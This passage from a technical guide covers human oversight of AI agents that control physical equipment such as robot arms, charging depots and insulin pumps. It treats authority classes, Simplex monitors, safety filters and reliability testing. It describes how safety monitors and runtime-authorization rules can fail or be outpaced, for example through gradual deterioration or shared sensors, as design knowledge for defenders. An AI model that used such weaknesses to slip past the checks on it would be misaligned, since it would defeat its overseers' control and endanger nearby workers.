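6. Repeat the exercise after any change to the model, its software, the network, the machine's speed or load, or the number of machines that each person supervises.

Applied to the three examples, the result looks like this:

| Decision | Time available | What a person can do |
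|---|---|---|
| Arm at rest: whether to grip an unfamiliar parcel | As long as the belt can wait | Approve |
| Arm stacking parcels badly, with nobody nearby | Minutes before the stack becomes unstable | Interrupt |
| Arm moving at 1 m/s towards a worker 1.5 m away who is walking towards it | About 0.6 s | Constrain beforehand |
| Battery: the next day's charging plan | Hours | Approve |
| Battery: charging that slowly overheats a transformer | Minutes to hours | Interrupt |
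| Battery: response to a sudden fall in frequency | About 3 s for each 1 Hz in the example | Constrain beforehand |
| Insulin pump: a change to the target glucose level | Hours or days | Approve |
| Insulin pump: an unusually large dose while the patient is awake | Tens of minutes | Interrupt |
| Insulin pump: the same dose while the patient sleeps | Tens of minutes, but nobody may be watching | Constrain beforehand, unless an alarm reliably wakes someone |

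The last two rows have the same dose, pump and time to harm, but at night the human decision time may extend until morning. An overseer should therefore fill in the table for the hour of the device's operation when people are least attentive, or set different limits for different hours.

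## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

The time test shows whether a person could approve or interrupt an action. The overseer still has to decide whether the agent should be allowed to take that action alone. Even if a robot carries crates over a walkway perfectly in every trial, the site's managers may forbid it to do so. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, likewise distinguishes what an agent can do from how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for it.

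### Four classes of authority

The overseer first lists every action the agent could take. The best starting point is every command the equipment and its software accept, because a description of the intended task leaves out actions such as resetting a fault or deleting a log.

Each action then gets three ratings:

- Severity is the worst plausible result for people, equipment or service.
- Reversibility is whether somebody can restore the earlier situation, and how long that takes. A paused charger can restart in seconds, but nobody can take back insulin from under the skin.
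- Time to harm comes from the measurements described in the previous section.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, recommends a similar exercise using impact, likelihood and reversibility, though it deals mainly with language-model agents in office IT. For a learned model that moves equipment, likelihood is hard to estimate until the model has run at the site for a long time, so a low estimate is a poor reason to let the model act with less oversight.

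With these ratings, the overseer assigns each action to one of four classes:

- Approve each time: the agent proposes the action and waits for a person. This suits serious or hard-to-undo actions that can safely wait.
- Act within preset operating limits: the agent acts alone inside limits that people have set. This suits actions that are too fast or too frequent for approval, provided that the worst action inside the limits is tolerable.
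- Act and report: the agent acts at once and tells a named person. This suits mild actions that the person can still undo before harm follows.
- Forbidden: the agent may not take the action at all. This suits actions that the job doesn't require, and actions that neither approval nor limits can make safe enough.

It's easy to put too many actions under "act and report", because a report gives an impression of supervision. A Modern War Institute article about military systems argues that if a machine finishes an action before its supervisor can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. The supervisor answers for the result without having made the decision. A report about an irreversible action is useful to an investigator, but it doesn't give anyone control over it.

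The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

### A depot charging 100 vans

Suppose a depot has 100 electric vans, each with an 11 kW charger. Together, the chargers could draw 1,100 kW, but the depot's manager has set a ceiling of 600 kW to protect the supply cable. Tonight the grid operator sends an import limit of 300 kW for the chargers, valid for 15 minutes.

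That is enough for 27 vans at full power, or for about 70 at roughly 4 kW, the lowest power at which chargers of this type usually work. A local agent decides which vans get power and adjusts the division every second as vans arrive, fill up or leave. In 15 minutes it divides the power 900 times, which takes 90,000 separate charger settings. Nobody could approve all of those, but a person can approve any change to the limits.

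| Action | Worst plausible result | Can someone undo it? | Time to harm | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the permitted power among the vans | Some vans charge too slowly | Yes, a second later | Hours | Act within preset limits |
| Stop charging a van whose battery seems full | The van misses its round | Yes, if someone notices in time | Hours | Act and report |
| Raise the 600 kW ceiling | The cable overheats | The setting, but not the damage | Minutes to hours | Approve each time |
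| Draw more than the grid operator's limit | A local transformer overheats | Not the damage | Minutes to hours | Forbidden |
| Reset a charger after its earth-fault protection trips | Someone gets an electric shock | No | Immediate | Forbidden |

The grid operator's limit can change without approval from anyone at the depot, but only below the 600 kW ceiling. If the agent needs more power than the current limit allows, it can draft a request, which a person checks before it goes to the grid operator. The vans keep charging under the existing limit in the meantime, so the request can wait.

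Each class catches different mistakes. Suppose twenty vans return late and the agent proposes raising the ceiling to 700 kW. An engineer who knows that the cable can carry only 630 kW will refuse. Approval fails if the proposal gives the wrong rating for the cable and the engineer doesn't look it up.

The preset limits include a simple check of the total, which rejects a division that adds up to 340 kW. If an agent confuses two lists of departure times and gives the whole 300 kW to vans that leave at noon, the limits allow it because the total is correct. They would also allow an agent to switch a charger on or off 900 times in a quarter of an hour, which would wear out the switch. The Modern War Institute's article similarly warns that harmless steps can add up to serious harm. The depot therefore also needs limits on change over time, such as a maximum number of restarts per van per hour.

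Under "act and report", a dispatcher can correct an action based on a wrong battery reading if they see the report in time. Suppose the agent stops charging a van at 01:00 because the battery reads as full, but the van needs another 30 kWh before it leaves at 05:00. Adding that much at 11 kW takes about two and three-quarter hours, so the dispatcher has to read the report and restart charging by 02:15. If the dispatcher first looks at 04:00, the van leaves 19 kWh short. A depot with nobody on duty at night should use a preset limit instead, for example by letting the agent stop charging only if the charger's own energy meter also shows that the battery is full.

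After ten false earth-fault alarms, an agent may assume that the eleventh is false too. The ban on resets stops it from acting on that assumption, but a working charger may stand idle until an electrician arrives. A list of forbidden actions doesn't block a dangerous command that nobody thought to list, so it is safer to forbid by default every command that the overseer hasn't placed in one of the other three classes.

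### What the December 2025 guidance recommends

In guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners advised owners to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, citing safety concerns and latency. The word "limit" allows some such control, but the agencies don't say how much. The US National Security Agency, which co-wrote the guidance, summarised the advice as putting a human in the loop for critical decisions (NSA, 2025). On that reading, the depot's agent may divide power by itself, since a person controls the limits.

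The agencies distinguish systems that only advise from those that control equipment. If a model recommends a change, operators can send the recommendation through their existing procedure for approving changes to the plant. The agencies give the example of a maintenance model that can read plant data but can't write anything back.

They give separate advice for an AI system that changes control logic, meaning the rules by which a controller turns measurements into commands. In the depot, setting a van to 7 kW is ordinary control, while rewriting the rule that ranks the vans is a change to the logic. The agencies suggest three ways of adding points where a person can intervene, and the depot could use them all:

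- Safety thresholds: the new ranking rule waits for approval if it would move more than a tenth of the power from one group of vans to another.
- Output from an alternative sensor: the agent can't change the rule while the main site meter and the sum of the charger meters disagree.
- State changes: a new rule takes effect only when the depot switches from day to night operation, and a person confirms the switch.

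Owners should also set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. At the depot, the conventional program could take over if imports exceed the limit for five seconds, or if three vans in a week leave without enough charge. It could then give full power to the 27 vans due to leave soonest. These figures are illustrative, because the agencies' guidance contains no numerical thresholds for this. Each owner has to choose them, which is difficult.

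The guidance says owners should ask vendors for the ability to switch AI features off, and their safety procedures should include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. It also says staff need to practise manual operation, since they may lose the skill if the AI usually does the work. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

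They also recommend checking whether established technology would meet the need before adding AI. The depot can do this by comparing the agent with the 27-van program. If the agent gets no more vans out on time, the depot gains nothing from the extra risk.

### The case for letting the agent act

Advocates of edge agents worry more about the harm that waiting can do. In an article for Federal News Network, Jennifer Robinson contrasts edge agents with centralised systems that depend on humans. In her example, a camera that detects smoke could start early containment even if the network is down. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) goes further and calls edge deployment an architectural necessity for autonomous operation. In a controlled test, its agents resolved 78% of charging-station incidents without human intervention.

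These are good arguments for running the software locally, but not for letting the agent act without approval, since a local agent can still ask someone on site. The advocates have a stronger case when the connection fails and nobody is nearby, because an agent that needs approval then can't act. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) gives the example of a robot that freezes mid-task because its rules are stricter than necessary. That would be dangerous if the robot were holding a crate above someone.

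In the charging study, the agent acts when its confidence is above a set threshold and passes uncertain cases to people. The study reports a false positive rate of 3.8%. But a model can be confident and wrong, and *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, warns that confidence describes the model's internal computation and doesn't guarantee that a physical action is safe. A depot can reasonably treat low confidence as an extra reason to ask a person, but high confidence shouldn't move an action out of the "approve each time" class, because the model's own score would then determine whether a person reviews the action.

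### Protective relays

For more than a century, electrical engineers have let automatic devices take drastic action without approval. A protective relay measures the current or voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker if it detects a fault. Waiting for a person would let a short circuit destroy equipment or start a fire.

A common type of overcurrent relay trips sooner when the current is higher. One widely used international formula for the delay, in seconds, is:

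t = M × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

I is the measured current, Is the current above which the relay starts timing, and M a multiplier the engineer sets. With M at 0.1, the relay trips after about 1.0 second at twice the set current and after about 0.43 seconds at five times. An engineer can calculate these times before installation and inject a test current to check that the relay trips when it should. The relay is also limited to one action, opening a breaker.

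Relays still make mistakes. In August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected a heavily loaded power line that had no fault, which helped spread a blackout that affected about 50 million people. The relay had followed its settings, and investigators could determine exactly why those settings made it trip under that load. Engineers could then change the settings on similar relays.

### Whether speed or learned behaviour is the problem

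People accept relays acting without approval because engineers can fully specify and check the rules relays follow, not because relays are fast. A timer that starts charging the vans at 23:00 follows rules of the same kind, and nobody approves its action either, even though it is slow.

If an engineer replaces the relay's formula with a neural network trained on records of past faults, the breaker is the same and the reaction is just as fast, but nobody can calculate beforehand when the network will trip it. As with the neural network that balances Helix 02, the engineer has to rely on tests, and an unusual fault may resemble none of them. The relay's long record of service is little evidence of how the new device will behave.

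The comparison suggests that the main reason to involve a person is that nobody can fully specify how the system will behave, and that speed determines whether a person can step in. A slow learned system can wait for approval, but a fast one can't, so it needs limits simple enough to check in advance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly uses automatic local protection for rapid physical hazards and relies on people for ambiguity, authorisation and serious decisions that leave enough time. The December guidance concentrates on learned systems because they raise more complex safety questions.

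Whether software is learned is only a rough guide to whether it can be fully checked, though. An engineer can test all million input combinations for a small network that has two inputs with a thousand possible values each, while hand-written software can be too large for anyone to check completely. If the depot's agent receives the charge of each van to the nearest percentage point, there are more than 100^100 possible combinations, far too many to test. But checking that its 100 settings total no more than 300 kW only requires adding them up. The depot can therefore accept unpredictable choices about which van charges first, provided that a separate, predictable mechanism enforces the 300 kW limit.

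### Changing the agent's authority while it runs

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed assignment of authority can become unsuitable as conditions and risks change, even if the agent stays the same. For example, a robot's speed limit may be too high once its brakes have worn. Several recent proposals therefore adjust an agent's authority during operation.

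Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, specify such a rule completely. It has six levels of authority, from 0 (least) to 5 (most). At each step it takes three numbers between 0 and 1, for trust (T), stability (S) and risk (R), and combines them into a readiness score:

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

The boundaries between the levels are scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. The rule then changes the agent's level as follows:

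- If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous step, the level drops at once to match the new score, unless it is already lower.
- If the score has been at least 0.05 above the top of the current level for three steps in a row, the level rises by one.
- In all other cases the level stays the same.

Suppose trust is 0.70, stability 0.75 and risk 0.20. The score is 0.535, which corresponds to level 3. A sensor then fails, and the values change to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70. The score falls to 0.24, and the agent drops to level 1 immediately. If the score instead falls to 0.24 in ten equal steps, each step is about 0.03. No step exceeds 0.10, so the agent keeps level 3 authority even though its score now corresponds to level 1.

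Shihab and colleagues tested the rule on 100 simulated runs of 100 steps each, with a sudden deterioration at step 40 and recovery from step 60. They compared it with several alternatives, including a symmetric rule that needs three consecutive readings to either lower or raise the level. Their rule reduced authority in the same step as the deterioration, two steps sooner than the symmetric rule. It began to restore authority after an average of 10.7 steps of recovery, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. Some of that speed came from restoring authority early. On average, 55.5% of its increases during recovery happened while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% under the symmetric rule.

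They then spread the same deterioration over 5 to 20 steps. The rule reduced authority only in the four runs that still contained a large enough single drop. On average, the agent had more authority than its score justified for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 steps before recovery, compared with 0.8 steps when the deterioration was sudden. Under the symmetric rule, the average for gradual deterioration was about 10 steps.

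This is a serious weakness for physical equipment, where brakes wear, camera lenses collect dust and batteries age. A builder could fix much of it by also lowering the level whenever the score stays below the current level's range for a few steps, however slowly it fell. The December guidance's thresholds for returning to conventional automation avoid this weakness because they depend on how poor the performance is, not how quickly it declined.

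The tests involved no human operator or real machine, and the six levels have no actual permissions attached. The simulator generated the trust, stability and risk values, so the results don't show whether anyone can measure them in a working robot. Shihab and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds without calibrating them on real data. The top level also couldn't be reached, because promotion from level 4 to level 5 requires a score of 0.85. The score couldn't exceed 0.77 in the simulation, and even perfect inputs would give only 0.80.

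In *Managed Autonomy at Runtime*, Ramaswamy and Wang (2026) propose a system in which an agent moves between five "gears", which include observing, suggesting, planning and executing. They simulated a factory cell of three robot arms in 10,000 episodes, with fault sizes based on measurements of real arms. The system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline. A baseline that misses nearly everything is easy to beat, so the comparison shows little about how the system would perform against a good conventional fault detector. The paper also proves that the arms never collide, but only under stated assumptions that a builder would have to check in a real cell.

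The rule that Shihab and colleagues tested makes both raising and lowering automatic. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a more cautious arrangement that gives an agent a separate grade for each skill. The system lowers a grade automatically when quality declines, but raising it requires evidence of competence and a recorded decision by a person.

The depot could apply this with three grades. In normal operation, the classes in the table apply. In the cautious grade, stopping a van's charging moves from "act and report" to "approve each time". In the lowest grade, the agent has no control and the 27-van program runs. The agent may not reset an earth fault in any grade. The system can move down a grade by itself, but only a person can move it back up, after finding out what went wrong. The person can take an hour over this decision, because the vans that leave soonest are still charging.

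## Limiting the agent with an independent safety layer

At the depot, the agent can safely choose which vans charge first because a separate mechanism keeps the total at or below 300 kW. That mechanism has to keep working when the agent fails, so engineers build it as an independent safety layer with its own software, its own access to the sensors and final control over the actuator. This kind of runtime assurance has two main designs. A Simplex architecture switches control from the agent to a simpler controller when danger is near. A safety filter leaves the agent in control but corrects its commands.

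### The Simplex architecture

Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on equipment where a mistake would be dangerous. It has four parts:

- The high-performance controller does the work. In an edge agent this is usually the learned model, and the design assumes that it will sometimes be wrong.
- The trusted controller is simple enough for an engineer to analyse thoroughly. It may only be able to slow the machine down or hold it steady.
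- The monitor reads the machine's state and selects which controller drives the actuator.
- The switching rule sets out when the monitor must change to the trusted controller and when it may change back.

One control cycle then runs like this:

1. The monitor reads the sensors and the command that the agent proposes.
2. It predicts the machine's state at the end of the cycle if the actuator carries out that command.
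3. It checks whether the trusted controller could still recover the machine from the predicted state.
4. If recovery is possible, the command goes to the actuator. If it isn't, or if the agent's command is late, the trusted controller takes over.
5. The agent regains control only once the machine is well inside the safe region, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

The monitor has to look ahead because an accident can become unavoidable before anything has gone visibly wrong. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 cm to stop. If it is heading toward a wall 10 cm away, no controller can prevent the collision. The set of states from which a controller brings the machine back to a stable condition is called the "region of attraction". Engineers can rarely calculate this region exactly for a real machine. The monitor switches too late if they overestimate the region,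 and interrupts an agent that was doing nothing dangerous if they underestimate it.

In the depot, the conventional program that charges 27 vans can serve as the trusted controller. If the agent's settings add up to 340 kW, the monitor discards all of them and the program takes over.

### Safety filters

A filter would keep more of the agent's plan. It looks for the safe command u that is closest to the agent's own command:

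minimise (u − u_agent)², subject to u being safe

Suppose the 340 kW was split among 40 vans at 8.5 kW each. The closest settings that total 300 kW give each van 1 kW less, so all 40 keep charging at 7.5 kW, whereas under Simplex at least 13 of them would stop. An insulin pump can use an even simpler filter. If the agent proposes 4 units and only 1.5 units remain under the hourly maximum, the pump delivers 1.5.

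For moving machines, many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive in the safe region and zero at its boundary. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant the engineer chooses. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all. For a robot that approaches a wall, h could be the distance left before a safety margin. With α at 2 per second, the robot may approach at 1 m/s when h is 0.5 m, but only at 0.2 m/s when h is 0.1 m. If the agent commands 0.8 m/s, the filter leaves the command alone in the first case and reduces it to 0.2 m/s in the second.

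Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) list several drawbacks of such filters in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and the solver may not finish in time if the machine has complicated dynamics. It may also find no solution, for instance when a robot has a wall in front of it and a person close behind. Near the boundary of the safe region, small fluctuations can turn the correction on and off many times a second, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the actuator.

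A third option is to blend the commands of the agent and the trusted controller, with more weight on the trusted controller as danger approaches. But the two commands can cancel each other out. If the agent steers left around a pillar and the trusted controller steers right, the average leads straight into it.

A filter works well when the limit is a simple cap on power, speed or dose, because the calculation always has an answer and takes little time. Simplex suits machines that need a whole manoeuvre to recover.

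### A braking example

Suppose a robot drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. It travels vτ during the delay τ before the brakes take hold, and a further v²/(2a) while braking at a deceleration of a. It stops in time if

d − vτ − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

The delay τ corresponds to the reaction time in the robot arm's formula. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = a(√(τ² + 2d/a) − τ)

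A Simplex monitor would hand control to a braking routine just before the left side of the first formula became negative. A filter would cap the agent's speed at v_max. With d at 0.5 m and a at 2 m/s², the cap depends on the delay as follows:

| Delay before braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s, for a layer on the robot | 1.32 m/s |
| 0.5 s, for a layer on a remote server | 0.73 m/s |
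| 2.72 s, the average for an alerted driver | 0.18 m/s |

If the robot drives at 1.32 m/s and the delay is 0.5 s, it hits the obstacle at full speed after 0.38 s, before the brakes start to act. With a remote layer, the robot would therefore have to drive at little more than half that speed whenever it came this close to something. Even the lower speed is safe only if the delay never exceeds 0.5 s, which the public internet can't guarantee, and when the connection fails, the only speed that satisfies the formula is zero.

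The part of the safety layer that stops the robot has to be on or beside it. Remote monitoring can add a second check, but messages from the server may arrive late. If the robot is designed to brake whenever a message is late, the timer that detects the missing message and applies the brakes is itself a local safety layer.

The formula also requires an accurate value for the deceleration, a. If a wet floor halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², a robot at 1.32 m/s needs 0.93 m to stop and overshoots by 0.43 m. The stopping tests with the heaviest load should therefore also use the most slippery floor. If a person may walk towards the robot, the separation formula used earlier for the robot arm applies instead, because it includes the person's movement.

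### Simplex around a neural network

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built Simplex layers for two machines controlled by neural networks. Both layers used a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine ran the neural network under Linux. The other read the safety sensors, ran the monitor and the trusted controller, and sent commands to the motors. The network had no direct connection to the motors, so every command had to pass the monitor. Three of the seven researchers work for Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor.

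The first machine was a pendulum that stands upright on the end of a rotating arm and falls over within moments if nothing corrects it. A small network with 769 parameters balanced it, with a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the monitor ran every 2 milliseconds. The monitor calculated an instability index:

xᵀPx

Here x contains the angles and angular speeds of the arm and pendulum, and P is a matrix the researchers computed beforehand from the behaviour of the trusted controller. The index is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the region from which the trusted controller can recover it. The monitor switched to the trusted controller at 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell to 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, the trusted controller steadied it, and the network resumed control.

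The monitor's calculation took less than half a microsecond, but the round trip to the network took up to 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available in 10,000 measurements. The monitor therefore also checked whether the network's output was fresh, and could switch if it wasn't.

Two details weaken the guarantee. First, to save computing time, the monitor checked only the current state and skipped the prediction described in step 2 above, so one bad command could in principle push the pendulum out of the recoverable region between checks. Nesti and colleagues never saw this happen, and they argue that their estimate of the region was cautious. Second, they tested the region's edge by sampling in simulation, with the pendulum's physical properties varied by 5%. They found no state wrongly marked as recoverable, but they acknowledge that such sampling can't rule one out.

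The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor. Its trusted side used LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor defined three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outermost zone limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the innermost zone stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

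The researchers tried to defeat this layer in several ways:

- They commanded nearly the rover's top speed, about 3 m/s, straight at a wall. It slowed in stages and stopped in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it. The layer issued a stop within the 100 milliseconds of one LiDAR cycle.
- They simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands to a maximum of 2 m/s. The rover weaved along the corridor, and the layer reduced its speed whenever the walls came too close. It finished the course without an emergency stop.

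These demonstrations don't establish a failure rate. The side zones also show how easily a safety layer can come to depend on trust in the agent. The researchers kept these zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They accepted this partly because the network could not command more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover avoided a collision in that run, but a safety argument for the layer should hold for any command the agent might send.

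Separation also has drawbacks. The pendulum's trusted side needed one processor core and a small real-time operating system, while the rover's needed two cores, a stripped-down Linux and robotics software that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Trust in that side becomes harder to justify as the amount of software in it grows.

### Letting the agent continue for longer

A cautious monitor takes control from the agent more often than necessary. Jäger and colleagues tried to reduce these interruptions on a wheeled robot that was intended for parcel delivery and had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path.

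Whether a trusted controller can bring the robot back to its path depends on how sharply the path bends. A single recoverable region that covered every bend would be small, so the researchers calculated a separate region for each range of curvature beforehand. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the controller. While the robot drove, the monitor combined only the regions for the bends just ahead. The researchers also used two trusted controllers. One drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more situations, and the other drove at 1.5 m/s and usually recovered sooner. The monitor could start with the slower one and switch to the faster one during the recovery.

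They then deliberately reversed the steering commands and measured how far the robot strayed. In the first simulation, which used the same simplified equations as the calculations, the monitor looked one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead. The robot stayed within 1 m in all 4,000 runs. With both trusted controllers, the monitor let the robot drift 0.44 m on average before stepping in, a modest gain over the 0.41 m with the slower controller alone.

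A more detailed simulation included wheel slip and sensor noise. After that, the researchers used the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation at each stage, in metres:

| | Looking 0.05 s ahead | Looking 0.5 s ahead | Looking 0.75 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified simulation | 0.98 | not tested | not tested |
| Detailed simulation | 3.28 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Real robot | 11.44 | 1.11 | 0.68 |

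The prediction that was sufficient in theory let the real robot stray more than 11 metres, because the simplified equations left out effects such as wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. The detailed simulation came much closer, but in it, looking 0.5 seconds ahead appeared to be enough. On the real robot, that setting failed in 3 of 43 interventions when both trusted controllers were available. The failures occurred when the monitor switched directly to the faster controller, so the feature meant to make the system less conservative also introduced a weakness. Looking further ahead fixed the problem but made the monitor intervene earlier.

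The researchers ran a final test on an urban track with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. They set the prediction to 0.6 seconds, between the setting that had failed and the one that had worked. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the layer intervened only three times in the parts of the runs they analysed. Three runs are too few to show that 0.6 seconds is safe, so I would be more comfortable with the setting that passed every physical test.

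The monitor itself was fast enough, taking 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst in a 50-millisecond cycle. The worst case was nearly 150 times the average, which the researchers want to investigate. This gap shows why it is important to measure slow cases in the safety layer too.

### Why testing cannot certify a learned controller by itself

A sufficiently reliable agent would not need an independent safety layer, but it is difficult to prove that an agent is reliable enough. Engineers express the reliability of a continuously used safety function as a rate of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, groups these rates into safety integrity levels (SIL). SIL 2 corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and SIL 3 to fewer than one per ten million.

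Suppose a controller fails dangerously at a constant rate λ. The probability that it gets through T hours without such a failure is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free period so long that a worse controller would have had less than a 5% chance of achieving it:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 3.0/λ

For a failure rate of one per million hours, the required test time T is about three million hours. One robot running day and night would need 342 years. A fleet of 1,000 would need about four months, or ten times as long for the SIL 3 figure. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the required time rises from 3.0 to about 4.7 million hours.

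A large fleet could manage this, but the result applies only if the test conditions resemble those in later use, somebody notices every dangerous failure, and the model stays the same. If the developer updates the model every month, those 1,000 robots accumulate 720,000 hours before the count restarts. Simulated hours cost less, but they can be very misleading, as the delivery robot example shows.

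Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) add in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model's good benchmark score doesn't show that the whole machine behaves safely, because errors can enter wherever one part passes information to another. Proving safety mathematically is also difficult, because proof scales poorly to large neural networks. They propose a Simplex layer as the last line of defence during operation.

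The layer makes it easier to prove that the system is safe, because a tester can trigger the layer deliberately. Suppose the agent issues a dangerous command once every 100 hours, and the layer fails to block one dangerous command in 10,000. Together they would cause harm once in a million hours. To show the layer's failure rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs to send it about 30,000 dangerous commands on a test rig and see it block them all. At one every ten seconds, this takes three and a half days. Engineers can also analyse the layer's code and calculate its hardware failure rates from component data, but they can't verify a neural network's judgement in these ways.

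### How safety layers fail

That multiplication is valid only if the agent and the layer fail independently. If 1% of the agent's dangerous commands occur in conditions that also disable the layer, harm happens about once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often as calculated.

The agent and its monitor can fail together if they share a sensor, power supply, clock or map. A hypervisor prevents a crash in the agent's software from affecting the monitor, but both can stop if the chip they run on fails. The rover's designers reduced one kind of shared fault by giving the monitor only LiDAR data, while the network could also use a camera. An insulin pump typically has a single glucose sensor, so a false high reading affects both the agent and any safety rule based on glucose. A cap on the insulin delivered over several hours still works, because the pump can count its own doses.

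A blind sensor is most dangerous when its output looks normal. A frozen image of an empty corridor resembles a live one, and a laser scanner may see straight through a glass door. The layer should therefore treat missing, old or implausibly constant readings as a hazard. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a LiDAR detector for cars that comes with a precise guarantee: it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

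y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and its settings. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 m, for example, the detector would be certain to find an obstacle at 10 m only if it stood at least 0.3 m high. The speed limit for the car follows from this guarantee. But the guarantee assumes that the sensor works and that obstacles don't move towards the car, so a pedestrian who steps into its path falls outside it.

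Needless interventions are a less obvious problem. In one of the tests on the delivery robot, the path-planning software changed the route slightly, the monitor misclassified the jump as a sharp bend, and the trusted controller took over for a moment. Estimating each bend from fewer points along the path would make the monitor follow real bends more closely but react to more noise, while using more points could make it miss a sharp turn. No setting eliminates both errors. On a factory floor, frequent false stops tempt staff to bypass the safety layer, which removes its protection.

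The layer can also work as designed while enforcing the wrong limits, as with the depot's cap on total power and the worn-out switch. The rover's software discards LiDAR points more than 0.5 m above the floor because the rover is no taller than that. If somebody later mounts a tall shelf on it, the shelf can hit a table edge that the layer ignores. In a grid battery, a limit on each unit's power doesn't prevent a thousand units from switching off together. An engineer should start from a list of hazards, find the limit that covers each one, and repeat this whenever the machine or its surroundings change.

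### Whether AI belongs in the safety function

Conventional safety layers cannot detect some hazards, and they stop for harmless objects. AI perception could help with both problems, which has led to a dispute about whether a safety function may depend on it.

Michael Bearman's position is the title of his EHS Today article, *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). The strongest reason for it is that if nobody can show that a neural network misses people rarely enough, using the network in the safety function puts an unproven component where proof matters most. According to Bansal and colleagues, safety certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable machine-learning outputs. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague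 stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but an autonomous forklift would have no driver to do so.

NVIDIA takes the opposite position in its announcement of Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software for robot safety. The company argues that traditional methods suit structured spaces but no longer work when robots operate outside cages, and it calls AI-driven safety "the key". NVIDIA sells the computers this requires, but traditional methods do have limits. A scanner on a forklift, for example, can't detect what is around a corner or behind the forklift's own load.

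Like the pendulum and the rover, the IGX Thor computer keeps safety functions separate from the AI. It has a "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run the AI. One version of the software also uses a hypervisor to separate AI programs running under Linux from safety-critical functions running under QNX, a real-time operating system. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building this hardware and software into its system for detecting people.

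NVIDIA's Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint is a reference design for warehouses that uses fixed cameras around the building. Neural networks process the camera images and report events, such as a person near a loading dock. According to NVIDIA's *Deploy the Safety Core*, the Safety Core then checks whether the reports can be trusted, combines those about the same situation and turns the result into commands for the equipment. A separate monitor continuously checks the health of the cameras.

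This supervision helps when a camera dies or a feed breaks. It helps much less when the camera delivers a sharp image but the network fails to recognise a worker in an unusual posture. The Safety Core would then receive no report of a person and would process that input correctly. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* explains that the safety software uses a perception feed but doesn't produce one. The safety island's rating, which NVIDIA describes as "SIL 3 capable", therefore covers only part of the chain. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* refers buyers to the current assessment documents for their configuration.

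The danger of a missed detection depends on what the AI's output can do. If the cameras can only trigger stops in addition to those from a conventional scanner, a miss leaves workers as safe as they were before, and a false alarm causes some delay. NVIDIA describes this kind of use when it says the agent slows or stops a robot as soon as an object enters a protected area. But if an "all clear" from the cameras lets the robot go faster or come closer than the scanner alone would permit, a miss can kill somebody. NVIDIA's reference case for the blueprint appears to be of this second kind, because the Safety Core controls when an autonomous forklift may enter a trailer that a worker might be in.

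Bansal and colleagues propose conditions under which a safety layer might use some of an AI's output. In their design for cars, a neural network identifies the lanes, and the LiDAR layer uses this to avoid a full stop for an obstacle in the next lane. They allow this only because lane detection doesn't depend on the obstacle detection that the layer checks. They prohibit the layer from using any output that feeds into obstacle detection, since one error could then affect both the detection and the check on it. Their design can also send the violated limit back to the agent and give it one chance to produce a safer plan before the layer overrides it. This avoids some stops if the agent can replan in time, but many of the robot models timed earlier could not do so near a person.

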